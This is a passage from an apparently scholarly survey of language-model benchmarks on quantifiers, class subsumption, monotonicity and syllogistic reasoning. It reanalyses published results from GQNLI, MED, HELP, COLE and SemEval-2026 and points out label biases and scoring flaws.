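Cui and colleagues may have formed their view while writing the items. They report that the hypotheses that gave RoBERTa trouble often mixed quantifiers with negation or combined several quantifiers. This is evidence about RoBERTa, but to measure the effect we would need to know how many hypotheses of each kind they tried. They also say the problem is worse in languages other than English, but they had only four XNLI items with both a quantifier and a negation. mBERT got two of the four right in English, one each in Chinese, German, Vietnamese and Arabic, and none in Spanish.

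### Counting tests without premises and hypotheses

Wrong answers on GQNLI can come from misunderstanding a quantifier, from failing at arithmetic or from confusing "neutral" with "contradiction". *GQG* (Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) removes the third source of error by having the model answer "true" or "false" to a question about a fully described situation. One prompt describes 50 circles, of which 7 are large and 43 small, then asks whether at least four of the circles are small.

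A program generated 18,360 such prompts from 12 nouns, 15 quantifiers, 51 ways of dividing 50 objects into large and small, and questions about both sizes. It also computed the correct answers, which avoids disagreement between annotators. Because the prompts cover every possible division, we can compare the cases in which a model accepts "at least three", for instance, with those in which the phrase is true. If a model accepts it only for four or more objects, it correctly treats the phrase as a lower limit but sets that limit one too high.

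Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld tested five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 46% to 52%, below the 53% that always answering "false" would give, and did not increase steadily with model size.

We can learn little about quantifiers from these results, because the largest model gave the same answer to almost every question. The paper reports a precision of 0.976 (the share of its "true" answers that were correct) and a recall of 0.475 (the share of true statements that it labeled "true"). Those figures fit its accuracy of 48.4% only if the two have been swapped. The corrected figures imply that the model answered "true" to about 96% of the prompts. Pythia models are not trained to follow instructions, which Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld acknowledge may have affected the scores. They did not test larger or instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4.

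A small additional experiment tested Mistral 7B on "at least half" with different nouns. Accuracy was only a little above 50% throughout and fell as the nouns became rarer, from words like "books" to words like "lidars". The meaning of "at least half" doesn't depend on the noun, so a model that had fully learned it would do equally well with common and rare nouns.

### "Most postmen carry mail"

Another way to test a model that doesn't follow instructions is to measure how strongly it expects a word. If the model takes the quantifier into account, "mail" should be more likely after "Most postmen carry" than after "Few postmen carry". Researchers usually measure this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a word given the words before it. Less expected words have higher surprisal.

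In 2022, Michaelov and Bergen used this method on 960 sentences from an earlier study of people's brain responses. The sentences combine 120 phrases such as "postmen carry" with four quantifiers and two endings, one typical ("mail") and one atypical ("oil"). A model counted as correct if it preferred "mail" to "oil" after "most" and "oil" to "mail" after "few". Larger models did better with "most" but worse with "few", which looked like a rare case of an ability that declines as models grow.

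Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same probabilities. When Gupta removed the quantifiers and compared "mail" with "oil" after "postmen carry", the results were almost identical, so the original test had measured how strongly a model associates postmen with mail rather than how well it understands quantifiers. Larger models have learned such associations better, which raises their score with "most" and lowers it with "few", regardless of how well they understand either word.

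Gupta's own test keeps the final word the same and changes the quantifier. A model is correct if:

- surprisal of "mail" after "Most postmen carry" < surprisal of "mail" after "Few postmen carry"
- surprisal of "oil" after "Most postmen carry" > surprisal of "oil" after "Few postmen carry"

The association between postmen and mail is now on both sides of each comparison, so it no longer decides the result. Scored this way, models improved with size, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. But even GPT-3 was right only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model would get the same score if it responded correctly to the quantifier in only about 22% of the sentences and guessed on the rest.

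In a second experiment, Gupta looked at each type of quantifier separately and found that models handled "few" and similar quantifiers much better than "most" and similar ones. Performance with "most" declined as models grew, the reverse of the 2022 result. The direction of the trend thus depends on how the researcher defines a correct response.

The probability a model assigns to a word is also an imperfect measure of whether it understands a quantifier. Few postmen carry oil, but people rarely have a reason to write that. A model trained to predict text could interpret "few" correctly and still assign "oil" a low probability as the next word.

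### The French version and the models of 2025

Researchers have tested much newer models on part of GQNLI in French. Skandalis, Moot and colleagues (2024), in *New Datasets for Automatic Detection of Textual Entailment and of Contradictions*, translated all 300 pairs by hand to create GQNLI-FR, which has 97 entailments, 100 neutral pairs and 103 contradictions. They found it harder for the models they tested than the French version of XNLI.

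Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *COLE*, included GQNLI-FR in a collection of 23 French language tasks and tested 95 models on it without worked examples. They used only 30 of the 300 pairs as test items. These are some of the results:

| Model | Correct out of 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 22 | 73.3% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Grok 3 | 20 | 66.7% |
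| Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o1 | 19 | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 | 18 | 60.0% |
| Grok 4 | 17 | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner, Mistral Large | 14 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 11 | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 8 | 26.7% |

Most of the commercial models scored well above the 48% that the best model of 2022 reached in English. This suggests progress, especially because the 2022 model had trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, while the commercial models were given only an instruction. But the tests differed in language and number of items, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

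The ranking is much less reliable. Each item is worth 3.3 points, and the sampling error on a score of 60% is about nine points. GPT-5 got only two more items right than Qwen2.5 7B, a far smaller model, and four fewer than o3-mini. These gaps are too small to show which of the three handles quantifiers best. Luck probably also raised the highest of the 95 scores.

DeepSeek-chat's below-chance score probably has little to do with quantifiers. The model also scored only 33.5% on SICK-Fr, a general entailment test on which DeepSeek-reasoner scored 69.7% with the same prompt.

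The prompt may have caused some errors. In the English translation printed by Beauchemin and colleagues, the model should answer 0 "if the second sentence entails the first", but the answer key uses 0 when the first sentence entails the second. The description of the three men at the stove entails "Most men wear blue", but not vice versa. A model that followed the printed instruction would therefore call this pair neutral and be marked wrong. Contradictions are unaffected because they hold in both directions.

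The strongest models evidently didn't always follow the instruction literally. The researchers used the same prompt for RTE3-Fr, a French translation of an early entailment test in which about half of the pairs are entailments. A model that consistently reversed the direction would get most of the entailments wrong, but GPT-5 scored 82.5%. Either the mistake is only in the English translation of the prompt, or models usually followed its intended meaning. But on a test with 30 items, following the instruction literally on three of them could lower a model's score by ten points.

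COLE's models all date from 2025 or earlier. The best public models of late 2026 solve far harder mathematical problems than counting twelve singers, so arithmetic is unlikely to limit their scores on GQNLI. They could still mislabel items where the label depends on a disputed reading of a word such as "few".

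## Subsumption: reasoning about classes and subclasses

In some GQNLI items, the arithmetic is easy but it is hard to work out which groups in the description are part of other groups. Cui and colleagues call this relation subsumption. One term subsumes another if it applies to everything the other term applies to. For example, "animal" subsumes "dog" because every dog is an animal.

Researchers use "subsumption" for tests of two different abilities. A model may need to know what words mean, such as that dogs are animals, or it may need to track the groups in a particular scene, such as whether the dogs that run are among the dogs mentioned earlier. Word meanings alone can't settle the second kind of question. AL Jallad and colleagues found that diagnostic test sets share no naming convention for the phenomena they cover, so it is worth checking what a "subsumption" score measures.

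### Six dogs, five of them running

One GQNLI premise describes six dogs, then says that three brown dogs, a black dog and a white dog run along the grass. To find out whether "One dog sits" follows, a reader can go through these steps:

1. Add up the running dogs: 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.
2. Count these five among the six, not as five more dogs. The premise never states this outright.
3. Subtract. At most one dog is not running.
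4. A running dog isn't sitting, so the number of sitting dogs is zero or one.

The hypothesis is true in one of these cases and false in the other, so the label is neutral. GQNLI gives the same label to "Some dogs sit".

Matching numbers would suggest entailment. "One dog" resembles "a black dog" in the premise, and six minus five is also one. But the subtraction only tells us how many dogs could be sitting. The sixth dog may be standing. Two other hypotheses, which are not taken from GQNLI, have definite labels although their numbers appear nowhere in the premise:

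| Hypothesis | Reason | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At least four dogs run | Five do | entailment |
| One dog sits | The sixth dog may or may not sit | neutral |
| Two dogs sit | At most one dog isn't running | contradiction |

Some items need both abilities. Another hypothesis about the twelve singers, of whom fewer than half are from Argentina and one is from Cape Verde, is that several do not come from Chile. A model has to know that these are different countries and work out how many of the singers therefore cannot come from Chile.

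### Changing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested knowledge of words by replacing one word or short phrase in each of a set of premises from the SNLI training data to make a hypothesis. A synonym or a more general word gives an entailment. A word for a different thing of the same type gives a contradiction. For example, a man holds a saxophone in the premise and an electric guitar in the hypothesis. Every new word occurs in the SNLI training data, so the models had seen them all. Three crowd workers checked each pair. Estimated human accuracy was 94%, compared with 88% on SNLI.

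| Model, trained on SNLI | SNLI | One-word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet added) | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet lookup, no training | | 85.8% |
| Always "contradiction" | 33.0% | 87.4% |

The last row follows from the label counts. Contradictions make up 7,164 of the 8,193 items, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat every model in the table without any knowledge of words. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and recommend the set only as a supplement to SNLI. The low scores partly reflect how readily each model labels two nearly identical sentences a contradiction. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will rarely choose that label.

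Differences in accuracy among the contradiction items are more informative, because a preference for one label can't explain them. ESIM's accuracy depended on how often the same two words had appeared in contradictory training pairs. It was 40% for word pairs that had never appeared there, 71% for those with one to four appearances, and 98.5% for those with at least 100. ESIM got 96% of colour swaps right but only 3% of planet swaps. It had apparently memorized many particular pairs, such as red and blue, without learning that different members of a category like colours or planets usually exclude each other.

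The set provides much less evidence about reasoning with classes and subclasses. Most items involve two classes on the same level, like lemonade and beer. Only 47 items are neutral, which is the correct label when the premise mentions a class, such as wine, and the hypothesis replaces it with a subclass, such as champagne.

### Knowing which way the inference runs

Knowing that puppies are dogs isn't enough to judge "No dogs bark" and "No puppies bark". A model must also know whether the position is upward or downward monotone. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, built the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED) to test this. They made most of it as follows:

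1. A program parses a sentence and marks a phrase in an upward or downward position.
2. Crowd workers replace the phrase with more specific ones.
3. The direction determines the label. The new sentence follows if the position is downward and doesn't follow if it is upward.
4. Three workers judge each pair. Only pairs on which all three agree with the computed label stay in the set, which was 3,354 out of 15,339.
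5. Where possible, the researchers swap premise and hypothesis to make another item with the opposite label.

With 1,314 further items from linguistics publications and older test sets, MED has 5,382 items and two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

| BERT, trained on | Upward | Downward | Non-monotone | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 44.7% |
| MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% | 59.9% | 71.6% |
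| Best fixed answer for each column | 65.5% | 63.3% | 99.3% | 50.4% |

After training on MultiNLI alone, BERT did far worse than guessing on downward items, as it did on the negated items of MoNLI, the noun-swapping test by Geiger and colleagues. Yanaka and colleagues counted only 77 downward inferences in the MultiNLI training set, so BERT had little opportunity to learn to handle them.

BERT may not have been comparing classes at all in many of these items. Adding "and" plus another phrase makes a description narrower, while adding "or" makes it broader. "Every man sang" therefore entails the longer "Every man sang or danced". The MED results for these two kinds of edit separate the direction of an inference from the length of the hypothesis:

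| Edit | Position | Hypothesis that follows | BERT, trained on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" phrase | upward | the shorter one | 94.3% |
| "or" phrase | downward | the shorter one | 80.4% |
| "and" phrase | downward | the longer one | 24.5% |
| "or" phrase | upward | the longer one | 4.2% |

A model would produce this pattern if, whatever the direction, it accepted hypotheses with words removed and rejected those with words added. This behavior resembles the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found with HANS.

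Length can't explain every error, though. For *FANCY*, Rocchietti, Achena and colleagues (2022) wrote 1,000 pairs about class hierarchies, many of them short and simple. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 90% on MultiNLI and 60% on these pairs. It got 82% of the upward items right (113 of 138) but only 15% of the downward ones (33 of 222). For example, it labelled "All birds fly" as entailed by "All seagulls fly". The two sentences are the same length, so the model seems to have used the relation between seagulls and birds without accounting for how "all" reverses the direction of entailment.

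BERT also seems to have confused "few" with "a few". "Few" occurs in 148 of the 394 MED items that every tested model got wrong. When Yanaka and colleagues changed "few" to "a few" or deleted it in these items, BERT's answers did not change.

The direction is fairly easy to determine by rule. In 2026, Choi used MED to check a tagger that combines a grammatical parser with a fixed list of trigger words, and the tagger identified the direction correctly for 88% of the items. Neither this figure nor the scores of BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019, show how well current language models perform.

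### Training in one direction

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) built *HELP* to supply the missing examples, using a program to generate about 36,000 training pairs. The program replaced words with more general or more specific ones from WordNet, or dropped modifiers, and computed the labels from the direction. The set has 21,192 downward pairs and 7,784 upward ones. Of 500 pairs the researchers checked, 146 were unnatural, including one with the sentence "You have no driving happening".

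Adding HELP to MultiNLI tripled BERT's accuracy on MED's downward items but lowered its accuracy on upward items by almost seven points. The researchers then trained BERT on between 50 and 5,000 HELP examples of a single direction. More upward examples made BERT better at upward inferences and worse at downward ones. Downward examples had the opposite effect. With 5,000 examples split between the two directions, BERT did better on whichever direction made up more than half.

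We should expect this if the model learns to accept a more general version of a sentence, a habit Choi describes in readers. Every upward example fits that habit, so the model can get all of them right without using the quantifier. Further upward examples strengthen the habit and so produce more errors in downward positions.

A model that took the quantifier into account could learn from upward examples without getting worse at downward ones. Adding MultiNLI to the training data limited the decline, and Yanaka and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size is the reason.

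Training on HELP improved BERT but also introduced a new error. In 240 MED items, two downward contexts cancel out. "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "Every cook who is not a man ran", because "every" and "not" each reverse the direction of entailment. BERT's accuracy on these items fell from 74% to 29% after this training. It had apparently learned to reverse its answer when a sentence contained a downward word, but not that a second one reverses it back. DeBERTa made the same mistake with double negation after training on MoNLI.

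The content of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Yanaka and colleagues compared HELP with a larger set of 500,000 examples that combine several quantifiers but require no knowledge of word meaning. On only 30 downward items from another test, the correlation between BERT's answers and the correct ones was −0.68 after training on MultiNLI alone, −0.49 with the larger set added and +0.30 with HELP added.

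### New combinations of familiar parts

A model trained on MultiNLI may fail on downward inferences simply because it has seen so few. To control for this, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) trained models on generated sentences in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* and chose exactly which combinations of quantifier and phrase change the models saw. The sentences used eight quantifiers, four upward and four downward, and seven ways to make a phrase broader or narrower.

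The smallest training set paired one quantifier with every kind of replacement, and every quantifier with one kind. For example, it might include "some" with "small dogs" changed to "dogs", and "several" with "dogs" changed to "animals". The test might then use "several" with "small dogs" changed to "dogs". A model that has learned the quantifiers and the replacements separately should be able to combine them.

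BERT got about 75% of the new combinations right, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers added all the replacements for one more upward and one more downward quantifier, it reached 100%. Two older kinds of network started near chance and never reached 100%.

However, BERT's accuracy dropped significantly when both sentences began with an adverb, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran". The adverb doesn't affect the inference, so BERT's rule must have depended partly on word position.

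The researchers also nested clauses inside one another, as in "Some animals which chased some cats which followed some dogs ran". BERT was trained either on sentences with up to one nested clause or only on those with exactly two:

| Nested clauses in test sentence | Trained on none and one | Trained on two only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 49.6% |
| One | 100% | 49.8% |
| Two | 75.2% | 100% |
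| Three | 55.0% | |
| Four | 49.9% | |

The failures on three and four nested clauses are not very damning, since people also find such sentences hard to follow. The last column is stranger, because BERT correctly labeled every sentence with two nested clauses but could only guess on "Some dogs ran", which is much easier for a person. It had learned to label one type of sentence without learning how the parts of a sentence affect the answer.

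### Classes from ontologies

Ontologies are formal catalogues of classes and their relations, and contain far more subclass facts than anyone could write by hand. In *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) built tests from four ontologies, which cover web data, diseases, food and genes. They used a logic program to work out which classes are subclasses of others. For each pair of classes C and D, RoBERTa had to fill in a word such as "Yes" or "No" between "It is a C?" and "it is a D". Half of the pairs are true subclass relations, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

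| RoBERTa-large | No examples | 128 examples per label | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named classes (four ontologies) | 54.6–61.7% | 91.0–93.4% | 95.4–98.7% |
| Compound descriptions (food and genes) | 50.4–56.1% | 88.4–90.2% | 95.8–98.8% |
| MultiNLI with two labels | 68.7% | 93.0% | 97.5% |

A compound description might define a sunflower seed as a seed that comes from the plant *Helianthus annuus*. The false version could replace "a seed" with "a fruit".

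The scores without examples depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so they are a poor measure of what RoBERTa knows. RoBERTa also can't learn the 43,000 classes of the gene ontology from 256 examples, so the improvement probably came from learning how to answer the question, using knowledge or cues that were already available. Some of the cues were simple, since a classifier that used only fixed word representations scored between 66% and 73% on named classes with the same 128 examples per label.

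A model could get a perfect score on He and colleagues' test by recognizing that one of two classes contains the other, without knowing which. An ontology may lack a true relation because nobody has entered it, so they used a pair as false only if no class in the ontology falls under both of its members. This rules out reversed pairs such as "animal" and "dog", because "dog" falls under both.

Putting the ontology in the prompt removes the need for prior knowledge. The model then has to connect stated facts, for instance that every spaniel is a dog and every dog is an animal, which is more like keeping track of the groups in a scene than recalling facts. *Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?* (2024) found that language models did well on subsumption in most cases when given a relatively small ontology this way.

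### The subsumption items in GQNLI

Cui and colleagues judged that 63 of GQNLI's 100 original problems require subsumption reasoning. Each problem has three wordings, for a total of 189 items. Of these, 90 are neutral and 99 are entailments or contradictions. The table gives results for all 11 model versions. "Four sets" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI.

| Model and training data | Neutral (90) | Not neutral (99) | All subsumption items (189) | Other items (111) |
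|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, four sets | 22.2% | 24.2% | 23.3% | 41.4% |
| ELECTRA, four sets | 3.3% | 52.5% | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| SBERT, four sets | 68.9% | 35.4% | 51.3% | 18.9% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 27.8% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 37.8% |
| RoBERTa, four sets | 21.1% | 33.3% | 27.5% | 59.5% |
| ALBERT, four sets | 33.3% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| BART, MultiNLI | 36.7% | 46.5% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| BART, four sets | 44.4% | 23.2% | 33.3% | 58.6% |
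| DeBERTa-v3, MultiNLI | 45.6% | 26.3% | 35.4% | 33.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3, with ANLI | 52.2% | 37.4% | 44.4% | 54.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3, with DocNLI | 86.7% | 17.2% | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| Always "neutral" | 100% | 0% | 47.6% | about 9% |

The DeBERTa version trained with DocNLI got 50.3% of the subsumption items right, the second-best result. Guessing would be expected to score 33%, but a program that always answers "neutral" would score 47.6%, only five items fewer than the model. The model's score is therefore weak evidence that it can reason about groups. Neutral items are common because descriptions like the one of the six dogs often leave open what the rest of a group is doing.

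Compared with the version trained with ANLI, the DocNLI version got 31 more neutral items right and 20 more of the others wrong. This net gain of 11 items comes from answering "neutral" more often, not from telling the labels apart more reliably. If we weight the labels equally and assume that entailments and contradictions are about equally common among the 99, the DocNLI version scores 40% and the ANLI version 42%. Always answering "neutral" would score 33%.

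Cui and colleagues noticed this bias and traced it to DocNLI's merged label for "neutral" and "contradiction". They don't explain how they converted that model's two labels back into three, so the conversion may have contributed to the bias. They also write that training with DocNLI lowered scores by 20.2 points on the items that don't involve subsumption. In their table, the loss on those items is 18.1 points, and 20.2 is the loss on the non-neutral subsumption items.

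Label preferences also make it harder to tell whether subsumption makes items difficult. Seven of the 11 versions did worse on the subsumption items than on the others, and four did better. But 90 of GQNLI's 189 subsumption items are neutral, compared with only about ten of the other 111. A model that seldom answers "neutral" will therefore do worse on subsumption items even if it has no trouble with subsumption itself. ELECTRA scored 24 points lower on the subsumption items, but almost all of that gap disappears if we leave out the neutral items.

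Comparing the 99 non-neutral subsumption items with the 111 other items is fairer, since nearly all of the others are non-neutral too. On this comparison, nine of the 11 versions did worse on subsumption, most of them by more than ten points. This supports Cui and colleagues' view that subsumption adds difficulty, which the overall scores had partly hidden. The evidence is still thin. The two groups contain only 33 and 37 different problems, so the sampling error on each gap is about 12 points, and all the models answered the same problems. The subsumption items may also contain more numbers or longer descriptions, which would make them harder for other reasons.

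## Valid conclusions that sound false, and plausible ones that do not follow

WordNet and the ontologies supply true facts about classes, such as that spaniels are dogs. When a test uses only true facts, a model can often answer correctly by recognizing that the conclusion is true, without using the premises. Researchers therefore also write arguments in which logic and world knowledge support different answers. Most of these are syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion, each relating two classes with "all", "no", "some" or "some are not". They combine quantifiers, negation and subsumption in very few words.

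An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion. Whether the conclusion is believable is a separate matter. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, illustrate the four combinations with these examples:

| Type | Premises | Conclusion | Answer from logic | Answer from belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. | Robins have feathers | valid | valid |
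| Valid, unbelievable | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. | Whales walk | valid | **invalid** |
| Invalid, believable | All flowers need water. Roses need water. | Roses are flowers | invalid | **valid** |
| Invalid, unbelievable | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. | Mice are insects | invalid | invalid |

The arguments about roses and mice have the same form, but the flaw is easier to see in the one about mice. Only the whale and rose arguments distinguish reasoning from recall, because a model that ignores the premises and judges only the conclusion gets the other two right.

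People, too, find arguments harder to judge when logic and belief conflict. In a 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of those with unbelievable ones. They also accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. They were therefore right about 90% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and about 43% of the time when the two conflicted.

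### Familiar hypotheses

Something similar happens in ordinary entailment tests. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna et al., 2023) tested LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM with random premises substituted for the original ones, so that the hypotheses no longer followed. It also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true. The models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they labelled the hypothesis true. For example, a model might answer that a sentence about umbrellas entails that Paris is the capital of France.

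McKenna and colleagues attribute this to memorized training text, which the models seemed to retrieve using the names in the sentence. This error differs from the annotation shortcuts of SNLI because it comes from pre-training and can occur even when a test's hypotheses contain no clues to the label.

### Fourteen models and 160 syllogisms

Poddar and colleagues adapted 40 syllogisms from psychology research. They made three more versions of each, one with nonsense words, one with the premises in reverse order and one with both changes. They ran 14 models on all 160 items with four kinds of prompt.

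Accuracy averaged 81.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Scores ranged from 51.9% for Llama 3.2 1B to 99.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and six models scored above 95%. On average, the models were 10.8 points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. This belief gap ranged from −13.7 to +46.9 points.

The gaps are hard to interpret because the researchers counted every nonsense conclusion, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 items where logic and belief agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A program that ignored the items and always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a "belief gap" of 52 points.

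We can estimate how much of each model's gap comes from such a habit. If believability had no effect on a model's answers, its gap would be:

expected gap = 0.52 × (accuracy on invalid items − accuracy on valid items)

The last column below applies this formula to the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | On valid items | On invalid items | Reported gap | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
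| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99% | 100% | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 92% | 100% | +7.9 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | 87% | 91% | +12.5 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 79.4% | 89% | 71% | −7.9 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | 43% | 100% | +28.0 | +29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 47% | 91% | +31.6 | +23.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93% | 46% | −13.7 | −24.7 |
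| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 16% | 98% | +46.9 | +42.9 |

Llama 3.2 3B has a gap of 47 points, almost exactly the same as the human one, but its tendency to answer "invalid" to nine items in ten can explain about 43 of those points. Gemma 3 27B tends to answer "valid", which hides a probable belief effect of about 11 points. Adjusting for these tendencies reduces the average gap across all 14 models from 10.8 points to about four.

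The corrected figure may be too low, because half of the items are nonsense and can't produce a belief effect. Leaving them out would have been better, since the other 80 items are spread almost evenly over the four types. Either way, almost no gap remains for the strongest models.

Poddar and colleagues asked the models only about validity, then scored the same answers a second time against the believability labels. Accuracy on this second scoring was 56%, from which they also conclude that the models judge plausibility poorly. A perfect judge of validity would score 51% on it, so the best models' low scores are a sign that they judge validity well.

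Different prompts made little difference. Four worked examples lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 79.1%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning had no measurable effect.

### What reasoning training changes

In the table above, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-Next, which has extra training in step-by-step reasoning, did worse than the ordinary instruction-tuned version, rejecting more than half of the valid arguments. Poor logic probably explains little of this, because the same model accepted over 99% of uncontroversially valid arguments in English in a larger study from January 2026. The test conditions may have caused the low score.

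The larger study, *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), concerns a difference between traditional and modern logic. In traditional logic, "All unicorns are hairy animals" implies that unicorns exist, so "Some unicorns are hairy animals" follows from it. In modern logic, the "all" sentence is true if there are no unicorns, so the "some" sentence doesn't follow. Of the 24 forms of syllogism that traditional logic counts as valid, nine depend on this assumption of existence and the other 15 are valid in both systems.

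Zang and colleagues filled all 24 forms with 200 sets of terms in English and Chinese, for a total of 9,600 syllogisms. In half of the sets, the subject of the conclusion is something that doesn't exist. Their main comparison covers 33 models and reports accuracy under each kind of logic. From those scores we can work out how often a model accepted each group of forms in English:

| Model | 15 forms valid in both (real subjects) | Nine disputed forms, real subjects | Nine disputed forms, non-existent subjects |
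|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 71% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B Thinking | 100% | 6% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 20% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 followed modern logic on every argument. Qwen3-0.6B scored perfectly under traditional logic, but it accepted every argument. Because the set contains no arguments that are invalid in both systems, the score can't distinguish applying traditional logic from accepting everything.

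Reasoning training moved Qwen3-8B almost completely from traditional to modern logic. Telling ordinary models to think step by step had a weaker effect. Larger models did not always shift further, since Qwen3-32B Thinking still accepted 41% of the disputed forms with real subjects. For these nine forms, the training mostly changed which standard the model applied, so whether it raised or lowered accuracy depends on which standard the answer key uses.

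Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the strangest results. Its answers changed with the subject matter even though the logical form stayed the same. It rejected conclusions with "some" when they were about things that exist and accepted them when they were about things that don't, the reverse of what the facts would support. Zang and colleagues suggest that counterexamples are harder to imagine when a class has no members. That might explain why the model accepted the conclusions about unicorns, but not why it was so strict about real things.

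### A competition to separate form from content

SemEval, a series of workshops in which teams compete on shared language tasks, held a 2026 competition on this problem. Teams had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of plausibility. In one training item, the premises are "not all canines are fish" and "no fish are mammals", and the conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but does not follow. Two of the four subtasks added irrelevant premises, and two covered 12 languages, although all the training data were in English.

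The scoring combined accuracy with a "content effect", which averages the differences in accuracy between valid and invalid items and between plausible and implausible ones. With both measured in percentage points, the combined score is:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Three systems on the English subtask without irrelevant premises illustrate how this works:

| Team | Method | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
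|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu, He and colleagues (2026) | Extract the form, then look it up in a table of the 24 valid forms | 100% | 0 | 100.0 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) | Fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real terms | 96.3% | 2.15 | 44.9 |
| Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* | Translate into logical formulas with Qwen3 4B, then run a theorem prover | 95.3% | 3.21 | 39.1 |

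Losing less than four points of accuracy cost Li and colleagues 55 points of score. Kartáč and colleagues show that much of this penalty is noise. The test had only 191 items, or about 48 of each type, so a few random errors will almost always fall unevenly across the types. If a is a model's accuracy as a fraction and N is the number of items of each type, a model with no bias at all should be expected to show a content effect of about:

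200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN)

For a model as accurate as Li and colleagues', this comes to 3.1, more than the 2.15 they measured. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four submissions to this subtask had a content effect that clearly exceeded chance. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which of the better systems was least influenced by content.

The measure also has the same weakness as the belief gap. A program that always answers "invalid" has a content effect of 50, although content has no influence on its answers. When Kartáč and colleagues had their model write formulas directly in the prover's notation, 18% of the formulas contained syntax errors and the content effect rose from 2.3 to 12.2. A likely reason is that the prover can't prove a conclusion from a broken formula, so valid arguments are labelled invalid.

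A lookup table made the final decision in Fu and colleagues' test, so the perfect score is also not evidence that a language model can ignore content. Kartáč and colleagues provide a better comparison, using 500 syllogisms held out from the training data. Qwen3 4B got 84% right when asked directly, with a content effect of 14.7. Accuracy rose to 96% when the prover made the decision. But when the model translated the sentences into formulas and judged the formulas itself, it scored 79%, with a content effect of 20.2. The formulas still contained meaningful words such as "computer", so translation alone did not remove the content.

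### Longer arguments

A standard syllogism has two premises and a limited number of forms, so a strong model may have learned them all. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a harder test, QMFOLBench. A program chains 5 to 20 rules of the form "every A is B" (the depth) and adds 5 to 20 further conditions joined by "and" or "or" (the width). It can also add up to 20 distractors, which mention some of the same properties but don't affect the answer. A language model then turns the formulas into English sentences about food, animals, universities or mathematics. To catch mistakes, the model translates the sentences back into formulas, and a theorem prover checks that the labelled answer is still correct.

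The set has 2,880 items, divided equally among "true", "false" and "unknown", which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral.

| Model | All items | No distractors | 20 distractors | Food | Animals | University | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
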